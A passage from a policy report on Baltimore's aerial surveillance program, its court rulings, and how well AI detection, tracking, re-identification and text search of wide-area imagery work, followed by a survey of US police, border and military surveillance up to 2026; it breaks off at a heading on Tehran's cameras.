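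The strength of that barrier depends on how the AIR program is defined. The ACLU of Maryland's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore City Police Department* (2020) describes the settlement as blocking "a similar surveillance program in the future". The settlement's text bars resuming the AIR program and uses the contract with PSS to define the program's participants, purpose and operation. A later department could argue that drones from another company, under different rules, are a different program. It would then face the Fourth Circuit's ruling on access, but not necessarily the settlement.

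The plaintiffs also eventually won an order to destroy the surveillance data. The District Court's *Order for Expungement of Records* (2022), dated February 17, requires the police to erase all AIR data and to direct PSS to do the same. It takes effect only when every prosecution that relies on evidence from the planes is final and the time for direct appeals has run out. Such evidence includes anything the police would not have had without the planes, even if they later found it again by other means. The delay protects defendants, who may need the images to challenge the case against them, but one slow case can keep the whole remaining archive in existence. In the assault case from the 2016 flights, the second defendant did not plead guilty until three years after the planes had stopped.

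## From human analysts to AI search

Judges Bennett and Wilkinson both treated the slowness of tracing people by hand as a protection. Livermore's Persistics had automated part of this work for the military by 2011. Programs from the last two years can find moving objects, link them into tracks, compare tracks with one another and search pictures for whatever a user describes in words. They do some of these jobs much better than others, and nearly all of them perform worse when objects take up fewer pixels.

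### Finding objects a few pixels wide

Because each car covers so few pixels, programs for wide-area imagery mainly detect movement. They can classify objects only roughly, mostly by size, as *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* explains.

*SDM-Car* (2024) describes frame differencing and background subtraction as the traditional methods for detecting moving vehicles. Frame differencing lines up two successive images and subtracts one from the other. Roads and roofs cancel out, and a moving car leaves two small patches, one where it was and one where it is now. Background subtraction builds a picture of the empty scene from many frames and subtracts that from each new image. Both methods lose a car that stops for long, and a misalignment of a single pixel can make the edge of every roof look like a moving object. Newer programs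 pass several frames at once through a neural network, which learns from labeled examples which changes are vehicles. *DeTracker* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses five frames at a time and corrects for the camera's movement inside the network.

Engineers have long tested such programs on a recording that the US Air Force released in 2009. It has 1,025 images, each covering about 35 square kilometers. *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery* (2019) used a version with 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, or 0.54 meters of ground per pixel, which is slightly sharper than Baltimore's 0.66. *HM-Net* (Motorcu, 2021) reached an F1 score of 96.2 percent at finding moving vehicles. F1 combines the share of real vehicles that the program found with the share of its detections that were real, so a score that high means it missed few vehicles and raised few false alarms. But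 the 512 training images and 513 test images all come from the same recording, so the score is weak evidence of how well the program would work in another city or season.

People are much harder to find than cars. Zhu and colleagues tested twenty detection programs on their 122-megapixel drone images, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how many objects it found and how many of its finds were real. The best score was 0.915 for cars and 0.384 for pedestrians. Nearly all the objects in these images covered at least 1,200 pixels, whereas a pedestrian in the Baltimore images covered about one pixel. Detectors can also lose accuracy when researchers move them from ground-level photographs to drone images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard detector lost half its accuracy this way and another lost 30 percent.

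Large images are also slow to process because a detector can take in only a small piece at a time. Zhu and colleagues cut each image into 432 overlapping tiles, more than 90 percent of which were empty because an image contained only 39 objects on average. Wider overlaps caught more objects that straddled a tile border but took longer. The twenty programs needed between 5 and 26 seconds per image, while the camera took a new one every two seconds.

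### Linking detections into tracks

A tracking program uses an object's recent speed and direction to predict where it should be in the next image. It then pairs its predictions with the new detections to minimize the total mismatch. An unmatched detection starts a new track, and a track ends after several frames without a detection. If the images are sharp enough, the program also compares colors and shapes. Position and appearance can both change a great deal between widely spaced frames, as Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) point out about drone video from combat in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*.

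Researchers use several scores for this work. The simplest, MOTA, adds up a program's mistakes over the whole video:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

An identity switch happens when the program assigns a new identity to an object it was already following. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains two scores that give more weight to identity. IDF1 measures how much of each object's path the program assigned to the right identity, and HOTA balances finding objects against telling them apart. The table gives recent results, including those of *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) on two collections of drone video. The order of the rows is not a ranking of the programs, because the scores measure different things.

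| Images | Camera | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force recording from 2009 | Wide-area, about 35 km² | 61.8% mean average precision | Motorcu |
| Satellite video of vehicles | 0.75 m of ground per pixel | 45.3% MOTA, 67.8% IDF1 | Chen and colleagues |
| VisDrone2019 | Drones at 30 to 100 m | 46.0% MOTA, 61.4% IDF1 | *Tracking the Unstable* |
| UAVDT | Drones above outdoor scenes | 55.1% MOTA, 74.7% IDF1 | *Tracking the Unstable* |
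| 122-megapixel images of cars | Drones at 50 to 355 m | 54.5 HOTA | Zhu and colleagues |

Tracking objects across images is harder than detecting them. Motorcu's program scored 94.4 percent on mean average precision for detection but only 61.8 percent for tracking in the same images.

The satellite result is the best guide to how well tracking would have worked in Baltimore, because the pixels are almost the same size. On real satellite video the program missed 3,909 vehicle positions, reported 4,109 that were false and switched identities 182 times. The switches matter most for following somebody. The program found about 11,600 positions correctly, so it switched roughly once in every 64. If the vehicles moved at two pixels per frame, which is typical for this satellite, that is one switch about every 100 meters. The satellite's shaking makes its video harder to track than images from a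 steadier aircraft, and a program can often repair a switch afterward. Still, software alone would probably not have followed a car across Baltimore at this accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well programs track cars in real time. Their most accurate combination of detector and tracker scored 54.5 when they ignored processing time. But it took about 18 seconds per image, and its score fell to 21.9 when they compared each result with the cars' positions at the time the result was ready. The best score with the delay counted was 26.3, from a faster but less accurate detector. The delay is a serious handicap for a police officer trying to intercept a car, but it doesn't matter to a detective searching last month's images. A program searching an archive can also check later images before deciding which car was which.

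### How long a track survives

Suppose a car passes *n* places where the software could confuse it with another car, and that the software chooses correctly each time with probability *p*. If the choices are independent, the chance that the track is still on the right car at the end is *pⁿ*. At 99 percent accuracy, a track survives 100 crossings with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9 percent, the chance of getting through 100 crossings without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the track probably right, when before it was probably wrong. That still would not be enough to follow someone over many days. At 100 crossings a day, the chance of going 45 days without a mistake would be 0.999⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 percent.

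Real crossings vary in difficulty and are not independent. A car might drive a mile on empty streets with no risk of being confused with another, then pass a dozen similar cars at one busy junction. A program's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy at the hardest junctions on the route. A wrong choice is also hard to notice afterward, because a track that has jumped to another car looks as smooth as a correct one.

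Software could limit the damage by marking the crossings where it was unsure and leaving those to a person. If an hour's track had 100 doubtful crossings and an analyst spent 30 seconds on each, the check would take 50 minutes, compared with two hours to trace the whole hour by hand. With five doubtful crossings, it would take less than three minutes. Police could therefore avoid most of the labor with an imperfect tracker, as long as it reliably flagged the crossings where it might be wrong.

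A program could also follow both cars after a doubtful crossing. Five such crossings would leave at most 32 candidates, and a detective could rule out many of them by seeing where they went. License plate readers also help, because each reading identifies the car and stops earlier errors from accumulating. If a car passed a reader after every ten crossings, a tracker that was right at 99 percent of crossings would have about a 90 percent chance of still following the right car at each reader, and the police would find out when it was not.

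### Joining broken tracks

Joining the pieces of a broken track is a re-identification problem, which researchers usually approach by comparing appearance. Their programs rank stored images by similarity to the image to be matched. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top-ranked image shows the right person.

The best results come from easy conditions. *HiHR* (2026) reports 75.5 percent Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that rank the right person first, for matching people seen from the air to people seen from the ground in computer-generated images. Real footage is much harder. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used video of 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Drones filmed them from about 6 to 120 meters up in two sessions, wearing different clothes in each. The best of ten teams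 reached 37.8 percent Rank-1 accuracy in searches from air to ground.

Height was the biggest problem. Hambarde and colleagues measured average precision, a score that is higher the nearer all the correct matches come to the top of the list. For matching one aerial video to another, the teams' average score fell from 23.1 percent at low altitude to 6.6 percent at the highest. Views from directly overhead also gave worse results than slanted ones. Even near the ground, a few meters can make a difference. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), Rank-1 accuracy fell from 36.0 to 15.9 percent when the drone climbed from 10 to 15 meters. The Baltimore planes flew at 900 meters or more and photographed each person as a dot, so programs that match people by their clothes or build would have had nothing to compare.

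With so little information, software would have to rely on place and time. If a car enters an underpass at 40 kilometers an hour, the program can check which cars come out the other end a few seconds later. If a person goes into a house in the evening, it can look for whoever comes out in the morning, which is how the Fourth Circuit majority expected analysts to work. This method works well only when there are few possible matches.

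Suppose a program wrongly declares a match in only 0.1 percent of comparisons, which would be far better than the contest results suggest for people seen from high up. If police use it to compare one track with 500,000 others, the expected number of wrong matches is

500,000 × 0.001 = 500.

Even if the program finds the right track in the archive, only one match in 501 is correct. If the police instead compare the track only with the 200 that began near the break within the next few minutes, the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.2. The program could therefore be useful for reconnecting a track interrupted by a bridge but nearly useless for finding one person in a whole city's record.

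A detective could narrow the 500 with other evidence, for instance by keeping only cars that a certain street camera also recorded. This works if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests mainly pick out white, medium-sized cars, the same wrong cars will pass both. If someone among the 500 has a previous arrest, the detective may also give that match more weight than it deserves.

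### From four points to a name

The Baltimore plaintiffs relied on *Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 study of phone records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which the Fourth Circuit describes in a footnote. The study used 15 months of anonymous records from about 1.5 million people, giving each phone's location by the hour. The locations were accurate to about 150 meters in cities and up to 15 kilometers in the countryside. Four randomly chosen points were enough to identify 95 percent of the phones' owners.

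"Identify" here means singling out one record. For 95 percent of people, four times and places picked at random from their record matched nobody else in the dataset. The researchers did not learn anyone's name this way, but someone who already knew four places a neighbor had been, and when, could find the neighbor's record and read the rest of the 15-month record.

Later studies put the figure lower in some places but support the main finding. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China, and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80 percent. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* concludes that adding more people to a dataset does little to hide any one of them. Home and work locations may be enough to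 identify some people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study that could identify up to 35 percent of a network's users from the two phone towers each used most.

Judge Gregory was right that aerial images don't make people anonymous. He thought it made no difference whether the points came from phones or from a plane, but the source changes how people are identified.

Aerial location points are much more precise than phone records. Baltimore has about 600,000 residents on some 80 square miles of land, so a square 150 meters on a side contains about 65 of them on average. A phone record that places someone in such a square leaves dozens of candidates, so it takes several records to identify one person. An aerial track gives a position to within about a meter, once a second. A single known sighting, such as a card payment at a food truck or a frame from a street camera, can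 therefore be enough to identify the right track.

However, a phone record follows the same phone for months, while an aerial archive consists of unconnected tracks. If police know where a suspect stood on four different days, they can find four tracks and link them, but only because they already knew that all four sightings were of the suspect. To find the suspect on a fifth day, they need another sighting or a way to re-identify the person. The finding that four points single out 95 percent of people therefore applies to aerial data only after somebody has joined the tracks. The hard part of joining them is matching tracks to the same person, which a phone company does automatically by logging the same handset.

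Identifying the person also requires another source, since a track may lead to a house where five people live. Software could check property records, plate readers and street cameras within seconds of the track ending.

### Searching in ordinary words

Tracks show where people went. To let users search the pictures themselves, engineers use an embedding model, which turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers. They train it on large numbers of captioned pictures, adjusting it until each picture's list is close to its own caption's and far from the others. The usual measure of closeness treats two lists *a* and *b* as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

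similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The software embeds every picture once and stores the lists. When somebody types a question, it embeds the question and returns the pictures whose lists are closest to the question's. Engineers no longer have to train a new detector for each kind of object.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tested this with Vexcel, a company that photographs cities from the air. AWS's *Embed the world* describes tests of about 100 versions of the system on images of Grant Park in Chicago, using two searches, "swimming pools" and "roads". The results were checked against OpenStreetMap, a public map. The best F1 scores were about 0.64 for pools and 0.56 for roads. The most helpful change was having a language model write a caption for each place and searching the captions as well as the pictures,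 which raised the pool score from 0.573 to 0.638. The test was small and AWS sells these models, but the scores are modest enough to be believable.

The user also has to decide how many results to ask for. If only eight tiles contain pools and a search returns 50, at least 42 of the results will be wrong. If 60 tiles contain roads and a search returns five, it will miss at least 55. A police department searching for something rare would not know beforehand which mistake it would make.

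Video adds movement, so a user can search for a ship leaving a dock as well as for a dock. For *AirVT-15k*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 15,504 drone clips of 15 to 30 seconds, with ten descriptions each. In a test on about 1,550 of the clips, their program ranked the right clip first for 32.4 percent of descriptions and in the top ten for 73.8 percent. Guessing would put it in the top ten less than 1 percent of the time. General models trained on everyday pictures do less well on footage shot from above. *TCMA* (2025) notes that the strengths of CLIP, OpenAI's widely used image-text model, only partly carry over to drone video.

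These results probably overstate how well the method works. A language model wrote the AirVT-15k descriptions from frames of each clip, so they are likely to mention whatever is most visible. The same program averaged 24.4 percent across six measures on CapERA, an older collection that began with descriptions written by people, compared with 63.7 percent on AirVT-15k. A detective's request might be more like CapERA's descriptions.

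The program also shrinks every frame until its shorter side is 224 pixels. If it did that to a 1,000-pixel-wide tile from Baltimore, a car six pixels long would shrink to little more than one pixel, and a pedestrian would disappear.

### Questions about tracks

Searching a table of tracks by words avoids this problem because the software doesn't need to recognize anything in a picture. Each row can hold an object's number, its position and the time. To answer "Which cars stopped outside this shop on Monday and then drove to the harbor?", the software searches for rows outside the shop on Monday, then for later rows with the same numbers at the harbor. Persistics already let trained analysts make such requests. A language model can now translate an ordinary sentence into one, so the user doesn't need training. Errors in the tracks can still make the answer wrong, and AirVT-15k does not test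 questions of this kind.

Such a table also makes other kinds of search practical. PSS's analysts usually started with a crime and followed whoever had been there. With tracks for everyone, a user could start with a place and ask who visits it regularly, or with a person and ask whom they meet. Tracing a week of visitors to one busy office by hand could take several analysts weeks.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could help to check the results. Zhu and colleagues tested twelve on 1,565 questions about their drone images. On questions about a single image, such as counting cars or describing where one was, accuracy ranged from 29.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 66.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task that required finding the same object in a different frame, eleven of the twelve scored between 49 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing, while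 GPT-5.5 reached 66.3 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so current scores are probably higher. But these scores suggest that a model that describes one picture well may still be poor at following an object between pictures. Zhu and colleagues propose giving models explicit tracks.

An agent would also plan the steps of a search and use other programs to carry them out. If a shop was robbed at 2:15, the agent could fetch the tracks near the shop, discard those that kept moving, look up the plate readers along the remaining routes, pull the street camera footage for the relevant seconds and write a report. PSS's analysts did much of this by hand and had up to 72 hours to finish. Before its work with AWS, Vexcel had tried an agent that combined aerial images with property data.

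Mistakes would add up in an agent's work as they do along a track. If each of five steps were right 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would be right 59 percent of the time. Human analysts also make mistakes, but they have to look at the images to write a report, while a supervisor reading an agent's report might not.

### The price of indexing Baltimore

Baltimore's planes recorded 1,916.6 hours in 2020. Taking one image a minute and cutting each into 192 tiles of one megapixel gives

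1,916.6 × 60 × 192 ≈ 22 million tiles.

In May 2026, Future AGI's price-tracking page *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0* listed the model that did best in AWS's test at $0.00006 per image, so embedding all 22 million tiles would cost about $1,300. CloudPrice's *amazon titan 1 embed image* listed an older Amazon model at half that price for bulk jobs, or about $660 in total, but that model did far worse at finding pools. Storage would be cheap too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* describes a model that returns up to 3,072 numbers per item. At four bytes per number, 22 million lists of that length would take up about 270 gigabytes, which fits on a single small drive.

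A person who spent one second on each tile would need more than 6,100 hours, or about three years of full-time work. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost roughly $184,000, about 140 times as much as the embeddings. For the whole pilot, 20 full-time analysts working 26 weeks would put in 20,800 hours, which would cost about $620,000 at the same wage.

But this comparison is misleading, because a $1,300 index would not do the analysts' job. Each tile covers a square about 660 meters wide, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels more than 800 meters in the minute between samples, so it would usually be in a different tile each time. The index could probably find stadiums, parking lots and large crowds, but it would be unlikely to notice a car and could not follow one.

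Replacing the trackers would cost more because it would mean processing every image. The fastest of Zhu and colleagues' better combinations took about 6 seconds to process a 122-megapixel image, and the most accurate took 18. At the same speed per pixel, 6.7 million images of 192 megapixels would take between 18,000 and 53,000 machine-hours, which would cost roughly $50,000 to $160,000 if a suitable machine rents for $3 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because those programs detect objects much larger than Baltimore's dots, and simpler motion detection might be cheaper.

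Even the higher figure is less than 5 percent of the $3.7 million requested for the pilot, most of which would still have to go to planes, pilots and cameras. The bigger change is in the amount of tracking. At two hours of work per hour traced, 20 full-time analysts could have produced about 10,400 hours of tracks during the pilot. If 5,000 people and vehicles were moving in view at any moment, the planes recorded about 9.6 million hours of movement, so the analysts could have traced about 0.1 percent of it. Software would try to trace all of it, but would make many mistakes.

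### What better software cannot recover

Clouds, fog and heavy rain hide the ground from ordinary cameras, and analysis cannot recover a street the camera did not photograph. A plane can fly under the clouds, but it then covers less ground. Nguyen and colleagues also list air turbulence, which blurs images taken from far away.

Aerial tracking can also fail when a person goes under a roof or trees. Software can estimate which of the people leaving a building is the one who went in, but the estimate gets weaker as more people are inside. Someone who enters a shopping center with 2,000 visitors and leaves by another door an hour later is almost impossible to pick out from the air alone. A camera inside the shopping center would solve the problem, and AI would make its footage quicker to search.

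How well an aerial camera works at night depends on its sensor. Infrared cameras record heat, so they can work without light, as the military's did over Afghanistan, and researchers have begun to publish infrared images for training detection programs. Cameras without infrared depend on headlights and city lights, so they would lose track of a car that parked on a dark street.

Software can get somewhat more out of a few pixels than a person can. A program that follows a car for two minutes has 120 images of it, and averaging them reduces random errors in the car's apparent color by a factor of about eleven, which might be enough to tell a gray car from a silver one. Averaging cannot reveal a license plate or a face, because none of the images contains one. Programs that sharpen blurred pictures add details typical of the pictures they were trained on, so a face produced from a single dot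 would be invented.

From May to October 2020, a period of 4,416 hours, the planes recorded 1,916.6 hours, often with two in the air at once. For at least 57 percent of that time, there are no images of Baltimore to search.

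## 2021–2026: what is flown and searched now

No American city appears to have flown wide-area cameras over its residents since Baltimore's last flight on October 31, 2020. Police and federal agencies now mostly fly drones with zoom cameras, which record far fewer people at once. Armed forces still use wide-area cameras, and manufacturers have made some small enough for light drones. AI search has spread fastest among cameras on the ground, whose footage can be used to identify people tracked from the air.

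| System | Whom it records | How long the record lasts | Who can search it | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Predator drones over US cities | Whoever the camera points at | Unclear | The border agency and agencies it assists | Not confirmed |
| Police drones sent to emergency calls | People at the scene, and along the way if the camera is on | Varies by department | Police, and agencies they share with | Plate reading in use; word search of drone video advertised |
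| Military wide-area sensors | Everything that moves in view | Eight hours aboard one model; longer in ground archives | Military units | Detection and tracking advertised; word search not confirmed |
| Maven Smart System (US military) | Whatever its many sensors cover | Unclear | A reported 20,000 users | Detection in use; plain-language interface reported |
| Tehran's cameras, as hacked by Israel | Everyone who passes | Unclear; access lasted years | Israeli intelligence | Reported by unnamed officials |
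| Flock Safety plate readers | Every passing vehicle, and people on some cameras | 30 days by long-standing default | Thousands of US agencies | Confirmed by search records |

### St. Louis comes within one vote

PSS nearly won a contract in a second city while its Baltimore contract was still running. In December 2020 Tom Oldenburg, a St. Louis alderman, introduced a bill that would have forced the mayor to sign a contract much like Baltimore's, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 200 In Session 2020-2021* gives the company's trade name as "Community Support Program". Oldenburg described the technology as "no-cost", which would have been true for the city if a donor had paid. *St. Louis Aerial Surveillance Program Gets Preliminary OK By One Vote* (Lippmann, 2021) reports that the aldermen gave the bill preliminary approval by 15 votes to 14,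 and that it had to pass one more vote to reach the mayor.

Arnold Ventures, the donor that had paid for both Baltimore trials, then dropped out. iNFOnews reported that it would not fund the St. Louis flights or the technology in general. Oldenburg still hoped to revive the planned 18-month trial until the Fourth Circuit ruled in June 2021. KMOX's *Court rules against police spy planes idea considered in St. Louis* treated the decision as the likely end of the plan.

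That ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and Missouri isn't one of them, so it didn't bar St. Louis from going ahead. It did make a lawsuit more likely and harder for the city to win, and the program had already lost its funding. A richer or more determined city outside those five states could still try.

### Federal drones over protests

In June 2025 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew at least two Predator B drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The Predator B, also called the MQ-9 Reaper, is the type of drone that carried Gorgon Stare over Afghanistan. CBP at first flew the Los Angeles drones without call signs, which made them harder to trace. Reporters identified the drones from flight data and air traffic control audio, and CBP then confirmed the flights (404 Media, *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*). Hobbyists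 had also noticed aircraft flying hexagons over the city, a pattern they associated with CBP's Predators (The War Zone, *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*).

DroneXL (2026) called this the first such deployment within the country since the George Floyd protests of 2020, when CBP flew a Predator over Minneapolis. But less visible flights were already routine. From March 2024 to March 2025, CBP flew drones about once a week to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency. *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year* bases its count on flight logs that 404 Media obtained.

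CBP said its drones do not have facial recognition and do not target activity protected by the First Amendment, according to Flying. A letter to the Department of Homeland Security, published by Senator Ed Markey's office, pointed out that the department could run facial recognition on the footage later. ICE has a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, and contracts with the face-search company Clearview AI. CBP's assurance has the same weakness as Baltimore's one-pixel limit, since it does not cover what anyone does with the pictures afterward.

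A Predator's camera films one place at a time, so it would have recorded the crowd beneath it rather than the whole city. But some of CBP's drones also carry VaDER, a radar that detects moving vehicles and people. palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* describes it as an AI program sensitive enough to pick up a rabbit. This kind of radar shows movement as dots across a wide area, by day or night and through cloud, so it is the closest thing to the Baltimore planes that a federal agency is known to fly. It's unclear whether CBP used VaDER over Los Angeles. There is no public evidence that CBP has flown a wide-area camera over a city, though the aircraft can evidently carry one.

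The federal fleet is growing quickly. CBP ordered another $265.5 million of Predator-type drones and equipment in March 2026 (Jamison, 2026). *Trump multiplica por 20 los drones en la frontera con México* (El Imparcial, 2026) reports more than 650 surveillance drones along the Mexican border, twenty times as many as before. Most of these must be much smaller than Predators, since few air forces own that many large drones.

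The Border Patrol, part of CBP, is also looking at drones that launch themselves. Procurement records from November 6, 2026 describe drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor, then use AI to detect, identify and follow several people or vehicles at once, day or night. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, notes that the agency was still researching the market and had not decided to buy any. Its tethered balloons carry long-range radar, according to Defense Daily's *QinetiQ US Nabs $170 Million CBP Contract For Aerostat Surveillance Program*, and don't photograph towns.

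### Who is flying that drone?

Outsiders discovered the Los Angeles flights because large aircraft are hard to hide from people with radio receivers. Small drones are easier to hide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires them to broadcast a serial number, but only the authorities can look up whose it is. Stanley (2026) explains in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* that the FAA also plans to let operators use a new temporary number for each flight. Observers then could not tell whether they had seen the same drone on two different days.

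This has already made some complaints hard to settle. During a surge of immigration agents into Minneapolis in early 2026, one activist said she had woken to find a drone outside her window, and residents reported many others. Stanley (2026), in *Drones for Intimidation*, took these reports as signs that agents were using drones to frighten people, but acknowledged that it is difficult to confirm them or to identify who was flying the drones. The agencies also cannot easily show that a drone was not theirs.

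### Police drones sent to emergency calls

EFF counts at least 1,500 US police departments with drones, and an association of police drone operators puts the number at 6,000 or more. Most of these drones are for occasional use, but in a "drone as first responder" program, drones are kept in rooftop docks and fly to emergency calls ahead of officers several times a day.

Departments need an FAA waiver to fly a drone this way, because the pilot sits at a desk and can't see it. The agency granted 976 such waivers between 2018 and April 2025, then simplified the process. By February 2026 it had granted more than 1,000 under the new rules, according to EFF. Far fewer departments have started flying. In March 2026, Stanley estimated that there were at least 50 programs.

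Flock Safety, a large supplier of police cameras, says that one of its drone docks serves a radius of about 3.5 miles, or 38 square miles, with flights of up to 45 minutes. Like a police helicopter, the drone records only what is in front of its camera, and only after somebody has called. The Baltimore plane recorded its whole area at once, with 32 square miles in each of its first images. The drone can, however, show a face or a weapon.

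The footage can still accumulate. EFF notes that police can store, share and analyze it like any other video, and that many flights in Chula Vista, California, went to minor calls about loud music, homelessness or mental health. Flock's drones can also read license plates from up to 2,000 feet away, The Appeal reports, and police can match these readings with those from street cameras. If a department left the reader running on every trip, a flight to a noise complaint would also log the cars parked along the route.

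Rules vary from place to place. Many cities publish a log of each flight and its purpose, and California requires police to announce a purchase in advance and report on use every year. Flock's sales method in Fort Worth, Texas, resembles PSS's. The company is supplying two drones for a year at no cost, with a police team of ten, according to GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026).

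### Wide-area cameras get smaller

Military wide-area cameras used to need a transport plane or a large drone. Logos Technologies, which made the Kestrel balloon cameras used in Afghanistan, now sells a pod, the RedKite-I, that weighs less than 25 pounds. It covers a circle four kilometers across from 12,000 feet and stores up to eight hours of images on board, according to Shephard Media's *Logos Technologies’ sensors for Insitu’s UAS*. Its 50 megapixels cover 12.6 square kilometers, or about half a meter per pixel, which is slightly sharper than Baltimore's images but over less than a sixth of the area. Navy SBIR, a US Navy program that funds small companies, describes the company's sensors as tracking "every vehicle and moving dismount" (person on foot) in the area below.

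An infrared model of Logos Technologies' sensor first flew on a large US Army drone in May 2023, according to ASDNews' *BlackKite Sensor Flies on US Army Group 4 UAS at EDGE 23* (2023). Infrared imaging would fill the nightly gap in a record like Baltimore's. The company had also announced a version for small tethered drones in 2021, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Logos Technologies*. A tethered drone can draw power from the ground, so it can stay up much longer than one running on a battery.

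Balloon cameras have improved as well. Logos Technologies' *Kestrel Block II* (2023) is specified to have eight cameras and 440 megapixels, and to cover 113 square kilometers from a height of 3,000 feet. Its images are archived for later tracing. Each pixel covers 35 centimeters of ground at a distance of three kilometers and 60 centimeters at five kilometers. By these specifications, it covers more area in more detail than the HawkEye II, and it does not have to land at night.

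The balloon's low height is a serious drawback in a city, though. From 3,000 feet (914 meters), a place five kilometers away is only about 10 degrees below the horizontal, so a ten-meter building hides roughly

10 × 5,000 / 914 ≈ 55 meters

of ground behind it. A balloon over a desert base would see nearly everything, but over Baltimore it would lose most people in the side streets of the outer districts. Several balloons could cover each other's blind spots.

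Elbit America, the US arm of an Israeli arms maker, bought Logos in November 2022 (Hartley 2022, *Logos Technologies joins Elbit America and Sparton DeLeon Springs*). Gorgon Stare is still for sale. Its maker now advertises that a message from another sensor can make the camera open a live window over a location without an operator's help (Sierra Nevada Corporation, *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*). That would ease the shortage of analysts a little, but it only automates aiming. No armed force appears to have confirmed searching a wide-area archive with queries in ordinary words.

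### Could satellites do it?

A satellite 500 kilometers up is at least 30 degrees above the horizon for everyone within about 730 kilometers of the point beneath it. That circle takes up about 0.33 percent of the Earth's surface. Keeping every place in view all the time would therefore need at least

1 / 0.0033 ≈ 300 satellites,

and in practice considerably more, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Each satellite would pass in under four minutes, so following one car for an hour would mean handing it over some 17 times, each time to a camera looking from a different angle.

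Companies already operate thousands of internet satellites, so the number alone isn't prohibitive. The difficulty is giving each one a camera that can photograph a whole city every second and a radio link that can send the result. The US Space Force plans to track moving vehicles with radar satellites, which would show them as dots rather than pictures. The optical satellites on order are meant for mapping, not for tracking where people go. The Journal of Space Commerce's *NRO Funds Accelerated Development of BlackSky Broad-Area Imaging Satellites* describes a contract for them with the agency that runs US spy satellites, and they should be ready by 2028.

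The same is true of commercial aerial photographs. Vexcel, whose pictures Amazon used in its search tests, photographs each city at intervals of months. A user could find new swimming pools in these pictures, or a car parked outside on the day of the flight, but could not track where the car went.

### Project Maven and the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find people and vehicles in drone video, which the military had too few analysts to watch. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs. Maven takes in video, still images, radar and radio signals from more than 150 kinds of sensor, then detects and classifies people and vehicles and marks them on a map, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. It can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour and weapons to use on them.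 Every regional US command uses it, and in March 2026 the Pentagon moved to give it permanent funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)).

Maven's largest test was the American air war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Officials confirmed that commanders used the system to help plan some 13,000 airstrikes in 38 days, or more than 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Users consumed 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. If Maven has about 20,000 users, as the technology site 3DTested states, that is a million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone could read, so most must have come from software processing material for other software or for short summaries.

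3DTested also repeats a claim that an Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim is secondhand and "output" could mean several things, but it bears on how few people can run such a system. If 20 people had to review 1,000 proposed targets an hour, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time, too little to check that a track had not jumped to the wrong car.

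There were serious mistakes in the war on Iran. On the first day, the bombing of a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) discusses Maven's part in choosing targets across the campaign. The finding of US responsibility for the Minab strike does not alone show whether software proposed the target or what a person checked before approving it.

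Commanders could also ask Maven questions in ordinary language, through Anthropic's model Claude. In April 2026 the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reported that the partnership with Anthropic was ending because of disputes over limits on fully automated strikes and on tracking US citizens. Anthropic's terms acted as an outside check, but a weak one, because the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

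Less is public about Ukraine. The United States and Britain have given Ukrainian forces precise targeting information, some of it from drone images. 3DTested states that Maven supplied coordinates in 2022.

### Tehran's cameras

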